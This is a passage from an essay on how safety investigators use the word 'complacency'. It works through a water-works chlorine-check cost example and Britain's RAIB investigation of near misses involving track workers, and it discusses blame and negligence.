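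The calculation requires the average cost of an unnoticed failure, not the £50,000 that this boil-water notice cost the company. Suppose the company's engineers estimate that 90 in 100 such failures would lead only to flushing the pipes, at £5,000 each. Nine would lead to a boil-water notice, at £50,000 each, and one would make people ill, at £500,000. The average is then £14,000. With that figure, four checks an hour is below the best estimate but within the range.

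This conclusion depends heavily on the rarest outcome. If five failures in 100 made people ill instead of one, and 86 led only to flushing, the average would be about £34,000 and the range would be 5 to 12 checks an hour. The operator would then have checked too rarely at any plausible failure rate. Anyone disputing the verdict would therefore do well to question the engineers' estimate of how often people would fall ill.

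The log also covers 20 uneventful nights when other operators were on duty, and they too checked about four times an hour. Before noticing the fault, the operator went 26 minutes without checking, from 2:08 to 2:34, while dealing with a pump alarm. For someone who checks four times an hour at random moments, about one gap between checks in six is at least that long.

The investigator could state the finding without the word "complacent": "The operator checked the chlorine level about four times an hour, as colleagues do on ordinary nights. The company estimates that an unnoticed failure costs £14,000 on average, and at that cost the evidence does not show whether the checks were too infrequent. They would have been too infrequent if the average cost were £50,000. The operator was dealing with a pump alarm when the chlorine level fell, and no alarm drew attention to the fall."

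If the average cost really were £50,000, the finding should state that operators at this works check too seldom, because the other operators check no more often. The investigator would then have to find out why. Operators at another of the company's works might know how often the controller fails but believe a failure only means flushing the pipes. Innes-Jones would call this a misperception of risk, and the company could correct it by telling the operators what else a failure can cause.

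The company can act before the investigator reaches a verdict. A low-chlorine alarm would be worth fitting at any of the costs in the table, unless it were very expensive or often gave false alarms. Even a timer would help, because three checks an hour at exactly 20-minute intervals would catch every failure that stays visible for at least 20 minutes, with fewer checks than the operators make now. But someone else would have to cover other alarms while the operators kept to the schedule.

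### How Britain's rail investigators used the idea

The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), which investigates railway accidents in Britain, applied Innes-Jones's framing to people who work on tracks while trains are running. These workers were not supervising automation, so the experiments on automation complacency provide little evidence about their behaviour. Innes-Jones had warned against applying such findings to other kinds of work, for example to explain why a builder does not wear a hard hat.

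For its *Class investigation into accidents and near misses involving trains and track workers* (2017), RAIB identified 71 incidents from 2015 in which a moving train could have struck track workers. It chose ten as representative and looked for common factors in the industry's reports on them. One of its 12 factors was "Complacency / Over-familiarity". Citing Innes-Jones, RAIB commented that perception and tolerance of risk might explain people's behaviour better than "complacency", but it kept the word in the factor's name.

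RAIB found this factor in five of the ten incidents and in 75% of its own earlier investigations and safety digests about track workers, where it was the most common factor. Lack of challenge, where colleagues saw a departure from the safety plan and did not object, appeared in 64%.

The 75% figure depends on how RAIB assigned the codes, a process it described as a "subjective assessment". Aerossurance suggested that "complacency" might have been a convenient label, though it noted that RAIB had published case summaries that readers could check. RAIB reasoned that "a more appropriate perception of the risks" might have prevented five of the 2015 incidents, but the same could be said of almost any accident in which someone took a risk.

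RAIB also had a code for unfamiliarity or inexperience, which it applied to 39% of its earlier cases, so at least 14% of those cases must have had both codes. Both can apply to the same accident, since a signaller may know a place too well and a track worker not well enough. But an investigator who has one code for too much familiarity and another for too little can find a problem with familiarity in almost any accident.

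A near miss near Doncaster in May 2015 shows what the label can hide. Three people who were renewing signal wiring walked back along the track after lunch without first having the line blocked to trains, as their plan required. A train came round a curve at about 50 miles an hour, and they got clear about three seconds before it passed. The whole team agreed that complacency was a factor, because they had walked along the track earlier without trouble and assumed they could do so again. (One safe walk is weak evidence. If one walk in ten met a train, nine in ten would still be uneventful.)

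The team leader also gave a more specific reason, which was that he felt he had "pestered" the signaller with calls about tests that morning and did not want to call again. The other two did not know what protection was in place, but they did not challenge him. The team clearly broke a rule, whatever their attitude. The leader's reason suggests making it easier to ask for a blocked line, a remedy that the label "complacency" does not suggest.

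RAIB also had some evidence about ordinary work. In Kent and Sussex, only 30% of planned line blockages went ahead in the year to May 2016, so plans and actual work often differed. This figure can't be used to work out how many teams went onto the track unprotected, because some of the remaining jobs may have been called off. Across the ten incidents and RAIB's earlier cases, conditions on site had changed from the plan 53% of the time.

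### What RAIB recommended

RAIB asked Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway tracks, to review how it developed leadership, people management and risk perception in those who lead track work. The review was also to cover how well other staff could challenge unsafe decisions. This is close to Innes-Jones's first remedy, better perception of risk. (Innes-Jones also recommended giving people a more accurate view of their own abilities and lowering the organisation's tolerance of risk.)

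Other recommendations concerned the work itself. One was that Network Rail should prepare site leaders better for circumstances that their plans did not cover. Network Rail was still implementing it in December 2018, according to a letter from the rail regulator to RAIB (Stewart, 2018). Another was to collect better data on the risks of different ways of protecting workers. Teams that relied on a lookout with only a flag, horn or whistle accounted for 36% of recorded near misses over two years. Network Rail had no reliable figures for how much work these teams did, so nobody could tell whether this method was more dangerous than the others or just more common.

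After a train struck track workers at Margam in Wales in 2019, Network Rail began a programme to reduce its use of lookouts. By January 2023 they protected only around 1% of activities, according to RAIB's *Protection of track workers from moving trains* (2023). *Occupational health and safety*, by the rail safety body RSSB, reported that near misses were close to record lows in 2023/24 and linked this to the near elimination of unassisted lookouts. In RAIB's *Near miss with track workers at Bookham tunnel* (2026), the chief inspector agreed that the change had made track work statistically safer.

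This suggests that relieving people of a difficult watching task can do more than trying to improve their attitude to it. The evidence is not conclusive, because other things on the railway changed over the same period. The new methods have their own risks, and RSSB noticed an increase in incidents involving line blockages and other track closures.

### Whether dropping the word excuses negligence

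Some safety professionals think investigators should use the word "complacency" more. The Nautical Institute's *Complacency at work* (2013) argued that investigators used to stop at causes such as "no dedicated lookout", and that deeper analysis shows complacency underlies many of them. It used the word to name the natural human response to a very familiar situation, not as an insult.

Attributing an accident to complacency replaces a fact an investigator can check, such as the absence of a dedicated lookout, with a claim that is much harder to check. A shipowner who learns that there was no dedicated lookout can assign one on the next voyage, but it is less clear what the owner should do after learning that the crew was complacent. If complacency is a natural response to familiar work, that is a reason to change the work.

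Investigators can criticize careless people without using the word "complacency", which answers a more serious objection to dropping it. A precise finding can be more damaging than a label. In the Uber crash, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down while her phone streamed a television show, and that is harder to excuse than "complacency". Dropping the word protects only people against whom there is no such evidence.

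Safety investigators also have a different job from employers and courts. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the International Civil Aviation Organization's standard for aircraft accident investigations, makes preventing accidents the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. RAIB works under a similar principle and states in its reports that nobody should use them to assign fault or liability. Network Rail judges its employees' conduct through its own "fair culture" process.

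One reason to keep these tasks apart is that people who expect punishment may hide what happened. In at least three of RAIB's ten incidents, some of the staff involved tried to cover up the incident or did not report it. RAIB did not establish why, but fear of discipline is an obvious possibility. Concealed near misses also make it harder to learn what normal work is like.

An employer deciding on discipline needs to know whether the person knowingly broke a rule that colleagues usually followed. A court deciding on negligence usually asks what a reasonable person would have done, which does not require a finding about complacency. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. Deciding whether a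 check is worth the effort involves a similar comparison.

But a finding of undersampling does not by itself establish negligence, because it may rest on a failure rate that the operator had no way of knowing. At the water works, a court might find that the company should have fitted a low-chlorine alarm, and it could do so without deciding whether the operator checked often enough.
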